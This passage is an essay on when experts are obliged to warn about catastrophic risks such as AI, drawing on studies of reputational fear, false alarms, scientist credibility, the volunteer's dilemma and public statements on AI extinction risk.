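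Withholding evidence makes a warning harder to check, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic found. An expert can partly solve this by showing the evidence to a few qualified people with no stake in the matter and asking them to state publicly whether they support her conclusion. If she refuses to show it to anyone, officials have little reason to believe her. Most warnings about AI need no secrecy. A mathematician worried about the speed of progress, for example, can publish all her evidence because none of it would help a terrorist.

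## Reputational cost and how far it excuses silence

A mathematician who publishes her evidence about AI usually does so under her own name, and if the disaster never comes, her colleagues may remember her as the one who panicked. Warning can carry a reputational cost, meaning a loss of standing, trust or career prospects. How far that excuses silence depends on how large the loss is, but scientists' fear of it is easier to document than the loss itself.

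### What people fear

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of this fear with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people if it emerged, but the money would be wasted if it never did.

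The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but the named group's average willingness was still slightly above the midpoint of 4.

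Another study tested whether people fear blame more when the danger is unlikely. It asked 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm. In one version 100 million people would die, with a probability of 1%, and in the other one million would die, with a probability of 99%, so the expected deaths were almost equal. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Willingness to pay averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame averaged 4.39 and 3.65. The unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, so some participants may have worried more about sounding hysterical than about being wrong. When 381 people in China answered the same questions, they were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

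The pattern was similar among 498 elected local officials in the United States, whose jobs involve such decisions. They imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. They leaned more towards writing anonymously when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million, though the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

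In the study closest to our subject, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning the public and the government about two AI risks, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They were told to treat both as equally important to prepare for. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one. These answers reflect what the researchers expect to happen if they speak, and are not evidence that any of them has kept quiet. Some presumably work for AI companies and so are not independent experts.

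Participants in other studies were more willing to warn if someone else had already done so, or if there was objective evidence anyone could see, such as an asteroid in the sky. There is little such evidence of catastrophic AI risk, so the first people to warn about it probably had the most to fear.

Most of these results come from imagined choices. People who say they would give up a week's pay may not do it, and they may be less willing to speak up in a faculty meeting than their questionnaire answers suggest. *Crying wolf* is also still a working paper. Caviola's website listed no journal for it in May 2026, and no other team seems to have repeated the studies.

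### Being wrong 95% of the time

The expert in the virus scenario has excellent reasons to warn. Even if the virus would kill only one million people, a 5% chance of it means 50,000 expected deaths. Preventing them for $10 billion would cost $200,000 per expected life saved, about a fiftieth of what American agencies are typically willing to pay. Yet there is a 95% chance that the virus will not appear and the expert will have persuaded the government to spend $10 billion on an unneeded vaccine.

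People who blame an expert because the harm she warned about did not occur are showing outcome bias. They are judging her decision by how it turned out instead of by what she knew at the time. A family that insures its house against fire has not made a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. Caviola and colleagues found that people thought a warning less justified when the harm had not occurred. Judges and lawyers did the same, which is discouraging because assessing other people's decisions fairly is a large part of their job.

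How much a false alarm, a warning of harm that then does not occur, should lower our trust in an expert depends on how likely she said the harm was. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that her estimates are accurate and a 50% chance that the dangers she reports are never real. If she warns of a 5% chance of harm and nothing happens, your confidence in her should fall only to about 49%, because that outcome was 95% likely if her estimates are accurate and certain if the dangers are never real. Ten such false alarms in a row should lower it only to about 37%. But if she had put the chance of harm at 90%, a single false alarm should lower your confidence from 50% to about 9%.

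Kat Woods makes the same point in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, which advises people to respond to a false alarm by asking what probability the warner had given. This advice works only if the warner gave one. In another of the *Crying wolf* studies, participants thought a warner more trustworthy and less to blame for a false alarm if she had said beforehand how likely the danger was.

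A low probability may also make people less likely to believe an expert's warning. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked 389 policymakers to imagine reading a United Nations report on climate change. The policymakers found a 5% chance of extreme warming less credible than a 95% chance of milder warming, although both figures came from the same report. The difference was small, and similar among 308 judges and lawyers, but larger among 201 doctors who judged estimates of how well a treatment worked. It is odd to find low probabilities less credible, because a 5% chance that something happens is the same claim as a 95% chance that it doesn't.

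In another experiment, the gap between low and high probabilities seems to have narrowed when the report added a second, more extreme figure. An expert might therefore give two figures, such as a 5% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of ten million, if she believes both. These results come from conference slides, so she shouldn't rely on them too heavily.

Research on weather warnings is more encouraging. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people in a simulated task trusted warnings less and made worse decisions after false alarms. But telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. An expert should therefore still give a probability, even though it may make a few listeners doubt her now, because everyone can later use it to judge her fairly.

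### What happens to scientists who speak

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether speaking out ruins their credibility, and researchers have tested this several times. John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans Facebook posts by a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The posts, described in Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, ranged from a bare finding about carbon dioxide to demands for particular policies. Wilson's credibility and trust in scientists as a group hardly changed, except that Wilson's credibility fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power stations.

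*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary by the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the team's experiment, published in 2017, but warned colleagues not to take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked. Another reason for caution is that a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy.

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, tested stronger forms. In their first experiment, 491 Americans compared an environmental scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with one who shared findings through the media and public lectures. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, and agreed with the two about equally. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist whom police had arrested at a railway blockade with one who taught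 and organised lectures:

| Rating | Arrested activist | Scientist who taught |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (out of 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Credibility of findings (out of 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Trust in others in the same field (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

Most warnings about AI are more like the public lectures than the rallies or the blockade. The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse did nothing that participants in either experiment would have called activism. Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing newspaper articles that gave information and suggested education campaigns, but the gain disappeared when the articles called for regulation. An expert worried about her standing therefore has a practical reason to warn without campaigning.

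In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) surveyed 2,856 Americans and found no sign that joining a protest made a scientist less credible than merely endorsing it. But they did not include a scientist who stayed out of the matter, so their result doesn't show how getting involved at all affects a scientist's credibility.

Most people seem to want scientists to speak publicly. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 out of 5, and 83% agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the public. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively promote particular policies. But people who like scientists to be outspoken may still resent one who raises an expensive false alarm.

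There seems to be no comparable experiment on scientists who warn about AI. The climate experiments also don't measure the opinion of other academics, which may be what an academic fears most. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with peers, who are the only people able to judge whether someone's research is sound. Dr Wilson could keep the public's trust and still lose the respect of the colleagues who decide on his promotion.

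Some evidence suggests that scientists fear reputational damage more than they need to. *Controversy matters* attributes the strong feelings on both sides of the debate about advocacy more to assumptions and anecdotes than to evidence. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* describes research in which people overestimated how much being wrong in public, and admitting it, would hurt their reputations. But a mistaken warning about the end of the world is different from a mistaken experimental result, and is more likely to have cost someone $10 billion.

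### Subjects that scientists avoid

Fear for their reputation can also stop experts from finding out whether there is anything to warn about. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed past predictions about climate change. They found that scientists had underestimated several important changes more often than they overestimated them, and called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suspected that scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion were partly responsible. If so, a scientist who tones down an alarming result may sincerely believe she is being careful. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* similarly criticizes health and earth scientists, and cites the climatologist James Hansen, who blamed "scientific reticence" for delaying public recognition of the danger.

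This evidence comes from one field, and AI researchers may not have the same habits. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a cautious estimate is unbiased. Both AI experts who find the risk frightening and those who find it negligible may have toned down what they say.

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap" that keeps scientists away from some subjects. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at around room temperature. In 1989 other laboratories failed to reproduce the original result, and the subject became known for bad science. After that, anyone who looked at new evidence risked being thought a crank, so few respectable scientists did, and their absence made the subject seem even less respectable. Price thinks this avoidance is dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would be much worse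 than wasting some time on it, as it would be with a warning of catastrophe.

Price had a practical interest in this problem because in 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and others. He remarked that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. They decided to lend Cambridge's reputation to neglected risks until researchers could tell which ones deserved attention.

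Cold fusion is an awkward example for Price, because the sceptics may well have been right. He bet on it, and in 2019 the three physicists judging the bets ruled that neither of the two inventors involved had shown that the effect was more likely than not to be real. A team funded by Google found no excess heat. A field's bad reputation sometimes keeps scientists from wasting years on it. Price replies that an idea can deserve a serious look well before it is probable, and he suggests a threshold of 5%. That is reasonable when a mistake wastes only a few experiments with palladium, but not when it leads to something as serious as a long halt to AI development.

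AI risk used to have a similar reputation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) suggests that many AI researchers had "Terminator-aversion", associating any mention of the subject with Hollywood films. It also records the common objection that safety researchers who did not write code were unqualified to judge. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so sure, and that questioning the motives of people who warn is a poor substitute for answering them.

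Three years later, hundreds of mathematicians signed a letter about the same danger. Warning about AI is probably much less damaging to an expert's reputation than it was in 2012, so an expert who decided then that the subject would ruin her should check whether that is still true.

### Credibility that other people will need

When an expert says that a false alarm would damage credibility, she may be worried about her own career, or that officials will ignore the next warning. Only the second worry concerns the people in danger, who may die if officials stop listening. It would be a reason for silence even for an expert with no concern for herself.

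Damage to an expert's reputation can justify silence. Suppose a virologist sees a 1% chance of an attack that would kill a million people, and thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will take effective precautions if she warns them. Her warning would save 2,000 lives on average. But suppose it would also reduce the chance that officials act on her next warning from 50% to 45%, and that the next danger, if it arises, will have a 10% chance of killing a million people. In that case, the loss of trust would lead to 5,000 more deaths on average. She should therefore stay silent now if she is sure the second danger will arise, but speak if she thinks the chance of that is below 40%.

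This argument is easy to abuse, because there may always be a worse danger to save one's credibility for, and an expert who keeps waiting for it never protects anyone. Silence can also destroy trust, because if a disaster happens and the public learns that scientists saw it coming, people will have good reason to ignore their reassurances afterwards. The virologist can often avoid the conflict by asking for an inexpensive investigation, which officials are unlikely to hold against her for long.

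A related argument concerns the reputation of the whole field. *AI Risk Skepticism* records the suggestion that researchers should avoid discussing the risks in public because doing so might reduce their funding, bring regulation or start another "AI winter", a period of little money for or interest in AI. Most of these are personal losses spread across many researchers. Someone whom AI might kill has no reason to accept that danger to protect the budgets of computer science departments. Regulation might harm the public by slowing useful research, but it might also be the right response to the danger.

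### How much of a career an expert must risk

Under both Singer's principle and Scanlon's, ordinary embarrassment would not excuse silence about a likely catastrophe. It is harder to say whether an expert must risk her career, and whether she must risk more when more lives are at stake.

If a warning were certain to work but also certain to end the expert's career, many people would say that she may stay silent when it would save only one stranger, but hardly anyone would say so when it would save a million. So even people who reject Singer's view seem to think that the required sacrifice rises with the stakes. Scanlon's original theory has trouble explaining this, because none of the million has more to lose than the one stranger did, but that seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to excuse her silence.

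Suppose the same danger threatens a million people, but the warning has only a one-in-a-million chance of averting it. The warning would still save one life on average, as in the first case, and again it seems she may refuse. An expert is therefore not obliged to give up her career over a catastrophic risk unless her warning has a real chance of averting it. An unknown lecturer who writes to a newspaper rarely has such a chance, though the head of a national academy might.

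The harm to the expert is usually uncertain as well. Accepting a one-in-fifty chance of losing a job is a much smaller sacrifice than losing it, just as driving to work is a much smaller sacrifice than dying in a crash. An expert deciding whether to warn should consider how likely the worst outcome is, as well as how bad it would be.

Warnings can become a heavy burden even when each one takes little effort. An expert who follows AI closely might find something worth reporting every month, and each report might take an afternoon and annoy a few colleagues. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, writing about aid to the poor, distinguishes two ways of judging such demands. On an iterative approach, we ask each time whether one more act would be too great a sacrifice, ignoring what the person has already given. On an aggregative approach, we also count her earlier sacrifices, so that at some point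 she has done enough.

The aggregative approach seems fairer, but it could excuse an expert from reporting an urgent danger because she has already done enough. Suppose our geologist has spent forty afternoons this year reporting unsafe dams. She has a strong complaint against whoever should have inspected them, and she may avoid places where she would find more. But if she comes across another dam that is about to flood a village, and nobody else is there, it would be deeply wrong for her to walk on. Past sacrifices do more to excuse an expert from looking for new dangers than from reporting an urgent one she has already found.

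Damage to an expert's reputation also adds up differently from time spent. The first warning may do most of the damage, because it gets her known as an alarmist, and repeating it may add little. But separate false alarms can keep adding to the damage. If she warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, there is a 60% chance that none of them will occur, even if her estimates are accurate. Most people will then dismiss her as a crank without considering those odds.

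### Tenured and junior researchers

The duty to warn requires experts with secure jobs to speak in some cases where those with less security may stay silent. Suppose a tenured professor and a researcher on a two-year contract discover the same flaw in an AI model. The people at risk have equal reason to want a warning from either. But the professor will still have a job next year, while the researcher's next post may depend on a reference from someone whose laboratory runs on a company's free computing credits.

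The purpose of tenure also gives the professor less excuse for silence. The American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement, which most American universities follow, justifies tenure as a means to academic freedom, including the freedom to speak outside the university. Someone who has accepted a job for life on those grounds can hardly excuse her silence by saying that speaking would be awkward. Tenure doesn't protect her from ridicule or from losing grants, and her doctoral students may suffer if her laboratory becomes unpopular. These risks are reasons to be careful about how she warns, and perhaps to find the students other support first.

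Senior scientists seem to speak more freely. According to *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health*, only the most secure scientists have consistently been able to call for fundamental change. *The gender gap in commenting* suggests that scholars may put off criticising published research until they are established, because they risk retaliation and damage to their reputation. Since women hold more of the junior posts, a rule that left warnings to secure scientists would mean that most warnings came from men. It would also leave out many of the people who know the newest AI models best, because they are young.

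A junior researcher who can't safely go public can still take her evidence to a senior colleague, who can check it and present it without naming her if she prefers. That makes the colleague's duty heavier, since he now knows of the danger and may be the only one of the two who can safely speak out. If he tells her to forget about it for the sake of her career, his advice is sensible given her own risk, but that risk doesn't excuse his silence.

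### Justified and excused silence

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in 1956. Someone who offers a justification admits doing something but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong, or at least unfortunate, but denies full responsibility. An expert's fear for her reputation can support either defence, depending on the facts.

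Suppose the junior researcher would almost certainly lose her job, and with it her right to live in the country, if she gave a public warning, and that the warning would add almost nothing to what officials already know. Her silence is justified because the sacrifice would be large and the benefit tiny. As long as she has passed on any new evidence she could share safely, she has done nothing wrong and nobody should press her to speak.

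The professor's case is different if he keeps quiet because he believes a warning would ruin him, when he would lose only a few invitations. His silence is wrong, because that loss is too small to outweigh the danger. But we should blame him less if senior colleagues told him stories of ruined careers and he had no way to check them. This excuse lasts only until he learns better. Then he should speak, and explain the delay if it has done harm.

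The distinction also affects what other people should do. If an expert's silence is justified, somebody better placed should take over, but if it is only excused, others should remove whatever misled or frightened the expert. Russell declined to censure scientists who depended on rich men or governments for their equipment, and his leniency is consistent with seeing their silence as either justified or excused. An astronomer who would lose his only telescope might have been justified in staying out of politics, while one who only feared awkwardness with a donor had at best a weak excuse.

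The damage to an expert's reputation often comes from colleagues. If members of a department laugh at anyone who mentions catastrophic AI risk, they share responsibility for the warnings their colleagues are too afraid to give. Price proposes that scientists stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot" in their arguments, because these express contempt for a person instead of identifying a mistake. Critics could still say that a warning was badly argued or false.

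### Anonymous warnings

An expert who can warn anonymously may no longer be able to cite harm to her reputation as an excuse for silence. For this reason, Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous systems that would show the public an expert's estimate, arguments, evidence and some information about her qualifications, but not her identity. The virus study gives some reason to expect more warnings under such a system. But it can't show whether those warnings would work, because the researchers had assured participants that officials would take an anonymous warning as seriously as a signed one.

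Whether an anonymous warning works in practice depends on what it contains. A computer scientist who has found a phrase that switches off a chatbot's safeguards can send it to a safety institute from an anonymous account. The staff can test the phrase themselves, so it hardly matters who sent it, and the risk to her reputation doesn't excuse silence. By contrast, an anonymous version of the letter to Nurse would have been almost useless, because its influence came from who had signed it.

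Many warnings fall between these cases, because they rest on evidence that takes judgement to interpret. For these warnings, it helps if somebody trustworthy knows who the expert is. Academic journals already work this way. Editors pick reviewers who know the subject, and usually do not tell authors who reviewed their paper. A national academy could do the same for warnings by checking an expert's qualifications and financial interests, then publishing her evidence without her name. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a related model. Experts answered anonymously, and the organisers published their pooled estimates. No single participant has to take the blame if a catastrophe that the group thought possible never happens.

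Even with this kind of confidentiality, the evidence may reveal who found it in a small field, especially if only five people had access to a model. The academy might also protect an expert who exaggerates, since she has less reason to be careful about her claims if they can't damage her reputation. It could reduce that risk by keeping a private record of each expert's estimates and how they turned out, and checking it before publishing her next warning.

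Where no such system exists, an expert can instead give her evidence to a colleague or an official she trusts. If she has a safe way to warn that would work nearly as well as a signed warning, fear for her reputation justifies withholding her name, but it no longer justifies silence. If no safe route would leave the warning believable, she still has to weigh what she would lose by signing it against the good her signature would do.

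Lucius Caviola also suggests that institutions regularly ask their experts to list every serious risk they see, including unlikely ones, with a probability for each. The experts would not need to be anonymous, because answering a routine question attracts less blame than raising the alarm unasked. Reporting a 2% risk also seems less hysterical when the institution has asked for unlikely risks. A university or an academy could start doing this next month, and its experts would then find it much harder to say that speaking up was too dangerous.

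## When other experts know too, and when an expert has done enough

An expert who could warn safely may still say nothing because dozens of colleagues know the same thing and she expects one of them to speak. If they all expect that, nobody speaks. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this problem as a simple game in 1985. Economists have since tested the game on real people, who behave better than the theory predicts.

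### The volunteer's dilemma

*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes a driver who passes a pile of debris on a busy road and wonders whether to phone the authorities. Many other drivers have seen it, and if one of them phones, her call achieves nothing. But if every driver leaves it to the others, the debris stays there.

The game in Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) has the same structure. Each of *N* experts gains *b* if at least one of them warns, and anyone who warns loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They all choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other.

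An expert who warns gets *b* − *c* for certain. An expert who stays silent gets *b*, unless all the others are silent too, in which case she gets nothing. Let *q* be the chance that any one expert stays silent. The chance that the other *N* − 1 all do so is *q*^(*N* − 1), so silence is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same strategy and nobody could do better by changing hers. That requires warning and silence to be worth the same, which gives

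*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

and the chance that nobody warns is

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

If a warning costs a tenth of what it gains each expert, the results are:

| Experts who know | Chance that a particular expert warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | about 23% | about 7.7% |
| 100 | about 2.3% | about 9.8% |

A village with one geologist would always be warned, but a village with a hundred would get no warning about one time in ten. As the number of geologists grows, the chance that none of them warns rises towards a limit of *c*/*b*, here 10%. Having more colleagues doesn't make the geologists better off either, since each still gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as she would get by always warning.

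The game also has equilibria in which one expert always warns and the rest never do, but its rules don't determine which expert warns. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite rational choice only if the players can communicate freely.

AI experts can talk to each other, and they can usually see whether someone has gone public, but not whether a colleague has written privately to a company. Some would also lose more than others by warning. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that such differences help, presumably because everyone can see who has the least to lose. A tenured professor should therefore not wait for her postdoc to speak, since the postdoc has more to lose.

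The ratio of *c* to *b* may be very different too. If the experts care about strangers, *b* includes all the lives that a warning could save. At a ratio of 0.001, even a huge group would stay silent only about 0.1% of the time. But if officials will probably ignore the warning, its expected benefit is much smaller, and each expert is again tempted to leave it to someone else.

The game assumes that one warning is enough, the way one call about debris will bring out a road crew. This is its least realistic assumption for AI, where no single letter has ever led a government to act.

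### What people do in experiments

Diekmann's players know that the danger is real, but people who are unsure have further reasons to hold back. They fear looking foolish if there is no emergency, they take other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, and they feel less responsible in a crowd. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) takes these reasons from earlier work in social psychology. A computer scientist who sees her whole department carrying on as normal may conclude that her colleagues have considered AI risk and dismissed it, and they may conclude the same from watching her.

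Campos-Mercade removed that uncertainty in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the victim, kept losing money until a bystander paid a fixed sum to stop the loss. When there was only one bystander, most helped immediately. With two, most waited several seconds, probably hoping that the other would pay, and with four they waited longer. Yet victims in the larger groups got help sooner and more often. About 30% of participants never helped, so a victim with only one bystander had a fair chance of getting no help. If people join groups at random, the chance that all four bystanders would never help is below 1%.

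Bergstrom and colleagues found that some people want to be the one who helps. They gave $10 to everyone in a group except one unlucky member, and any of the others could compensate that member by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered as soon as they could, although they could have waited for somebody else to do it. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group would learn the helper's name, and lowest when it cost $4 and the helper stayed anonymous. Participants in *Crying wolf*, by contrast, were more willing to warn anonymously. A signed warning can bring blame as well as credit, while a gift to an unlucky stranger rarely brings blame.

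Other experimental results also depart from the theory. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of between three and about a hundred people and found no steady decline in volunteering as groups grew. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that people in larger groups are less likely to volunteer, but that experiments typically do not find that larger groups are less likely to have at least one volunteer.

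These games last seconds and involve a few dollars, so they are a poor guide to what people will do when their careers are at stake. They still suggest that if a hundred experts know of a flaw that one report would fix, somebody will probably report it, even if most wait for someone else. Bergstrom and colleagues add that eager volunteers are enough to solve the problem "unless widespread participation is needed", as it may well be to convince a government that AI could cause a catastrophe.

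### Who owes the warning

When many people could give a warning, each might have a duty to give it until somebody does. Alternatively, each might have a duty to do only a fair share of the work, or the duty might belong to the group, whose members would then have to organise themselves to give the warning.

Suppose five computer scientists who don't know of each other have each found the phrase that switches off a chatbot's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They can't agree on who will report it, and a fifth of a report is useless to the developer, so each must make a full report unless she knows that someone else has. Thinking it likely is not enough, because if she is 90% sure that the developer has been told, staying silent leaves a 10% chance that the safeguards will stay broken, while a duplicate report wastes only an evening of her time and a few minutes of the developer's.

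An individual expert's duty is harder to define when famous scientists have already announced the danger. If everyone has a duty to give a full warning only until someone gives it, then every other expert has been free to keep quiet since May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. One could reply that a warning hasn't been given until the people who can act have understood it, but that would absurdly leave every computer science lecturer responsible for the entire job of convincing the world's governments.

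Dividing the work into shares is more realistic. One expert can brief an MP, another can check a safety test, and a third can sign a letter. The idea of shares also explains why experts who signed early, when it was embarrassing, might resent colleagues who agreed with them but kept quiet. But an expert can owe people in danger more than a fair share of the work. If two bystanders see two children drowning and one bystander walks off, the other should still save the second child after saving the first. Likewise, an expert whose colleagues do nothing should do some of their work too, at least until the extra sacrifice becomes large.

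Some things can only be done by a group. A single mathematician, for example, cannot show that mathematicians agree. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* argues that in such cases individuals have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and that the group then has the duty to act. According to Michael Doan, the philosopher Virginia Held went further and thought that even a random collection of people can sometimes be morally responsible for failing to act together. Stephanie Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that when people could do more good together than separately, they have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate. An expert can do this by telling a colleague, "I would sign if you did."

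That takes almost no effort, so it is hard to excuse leaving it out. But a hundred experts could all be willing to sign a letter that none of them writes, and then the volunteer's dilemma has moved from giving the warning to drafting it. Somebody like Green, who invited other mathematicians to add their names to the fellows' warning, has to want to do it, and the others should at least reply when asked to sign.

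### What one more voice adds

An official who has seen 500 signatures on a warning about AI learns almost nothing new about AI from the 501st, especially if all the signatories formed their views from the same published results. Another expert adds more if she has checked the evidence herself, works in a field where few people have spoken up so far, or is known as a sceptic.

An expert's signature on an open letter can show that she agrees with other experts, but an official reading the letter needs to know how many people could have signed. A letter signed by 500 of a field's 600 experts represents the field. If the field has 50,000 experts, the same 500 may be an unusual minority, or the organisers may not have reached the rest. The official can't tell which from the list of names, because it doesn't show how many people refused, ignored the invitation or never saw it.

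The best-known joint warning about AI is a single sentence from May 2023. The sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped the sentence would make the subject more acceptable to discuss.

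A short statement suits that purpose. An academic who feared being the only one in her department to mention extinction could now point to the most famous people in the field. But the sentence is an incomplete warning because it gives no probability, date or evidence. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% this century and someone who thinks it is 50% this decade could both sign in good faith. The statement also listed creators and independent experts together, so readers who wanted only signatories without a stake in AI companies had to pick them out.

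The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, organised it, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, and a later list on the institute's website appears to show 134,015.

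A politician can learn something about public feeling from so many names, but less about expert opinion, because most of the signatories are not experts. The quotations in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also show that the signatories do not all want the same thing for the same reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that turns people into "slop junkies" and serves them advertisements, while the former national security official Jon Wolfsthal worries about a lethal technology escaping human control. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says "experts want to ban it", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures.

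Tegmark also says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which exaggerates the institute's own poll. The poll found that 5% supported the present state of unregulated development, but this does not show that the other 95% oppose a race. Its finding that 64% want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable is better evidence of opposition to a race.

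An expert who agrees with all of a joint letter can easily add her voice by signing it. If she agrees with only part, she can publish a paragraph saying which part. The organisers could make a letter much more informative to politicians by asking each signatory for a private estimate of the risk, then printing the range of answers, the evidence and the number of people who declined, though they might get fewer signatures.

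### Whether warnings persuade anyone

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

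Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who filled in questionnaires before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not move: 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. How much they already knew about the subject made a clear difference:

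| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Another participant had heard nothing about the subject before. In the bottom row, two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

The study is encouraging for people who give warnings, but it is weak evidence. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Some participants may have felt that they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even anonymously. Soares, who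 gave the talk, also helped write the study.

The study also measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so a charming speaker with a bad argument might have moved the newcomers just as far. It didn't track whether anyone went on to do something. Agreement with the 2023 statement, which the questionnaire repeated, rose from 93% to 96%, but people can agree that something should be a global priority without acting on it.

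Even so, the pattern is a reason to doubt experts who excuse themselves by saying that everyone has already heard about the risks. An expert who says this is probably thinking of her colleagues. An MP who knows a little about AI risk may be more like the newcomers at Harvard. An hour with a patient expert who answers the MP's objections could do more than another signature.

### Whom to tell first

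When an expert finds a flaw in a particular AI system, she should usually tell the developer first, then a regulator or safety institute if the developer does too little, and the public last. The developer can normally fix the flaw fastest. A regulator may be able to force a reluctant developer to act, or at least find out why it hasn't. Publicity puts pressure on both, but it can't be taken back.

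An expert should go straight to the regulator if the developer already knows about the flaw and has decided not to fix it, or if she has good reason to think the developer would destroy the evidence. If people are in immediate danger and could protect themselves, she should tell them at once, as a geologist would phone the village below a failing dam before finding out who owns it. California requires developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about a serious AI incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and an outside expert could reasonably hold herself to the same deadline.

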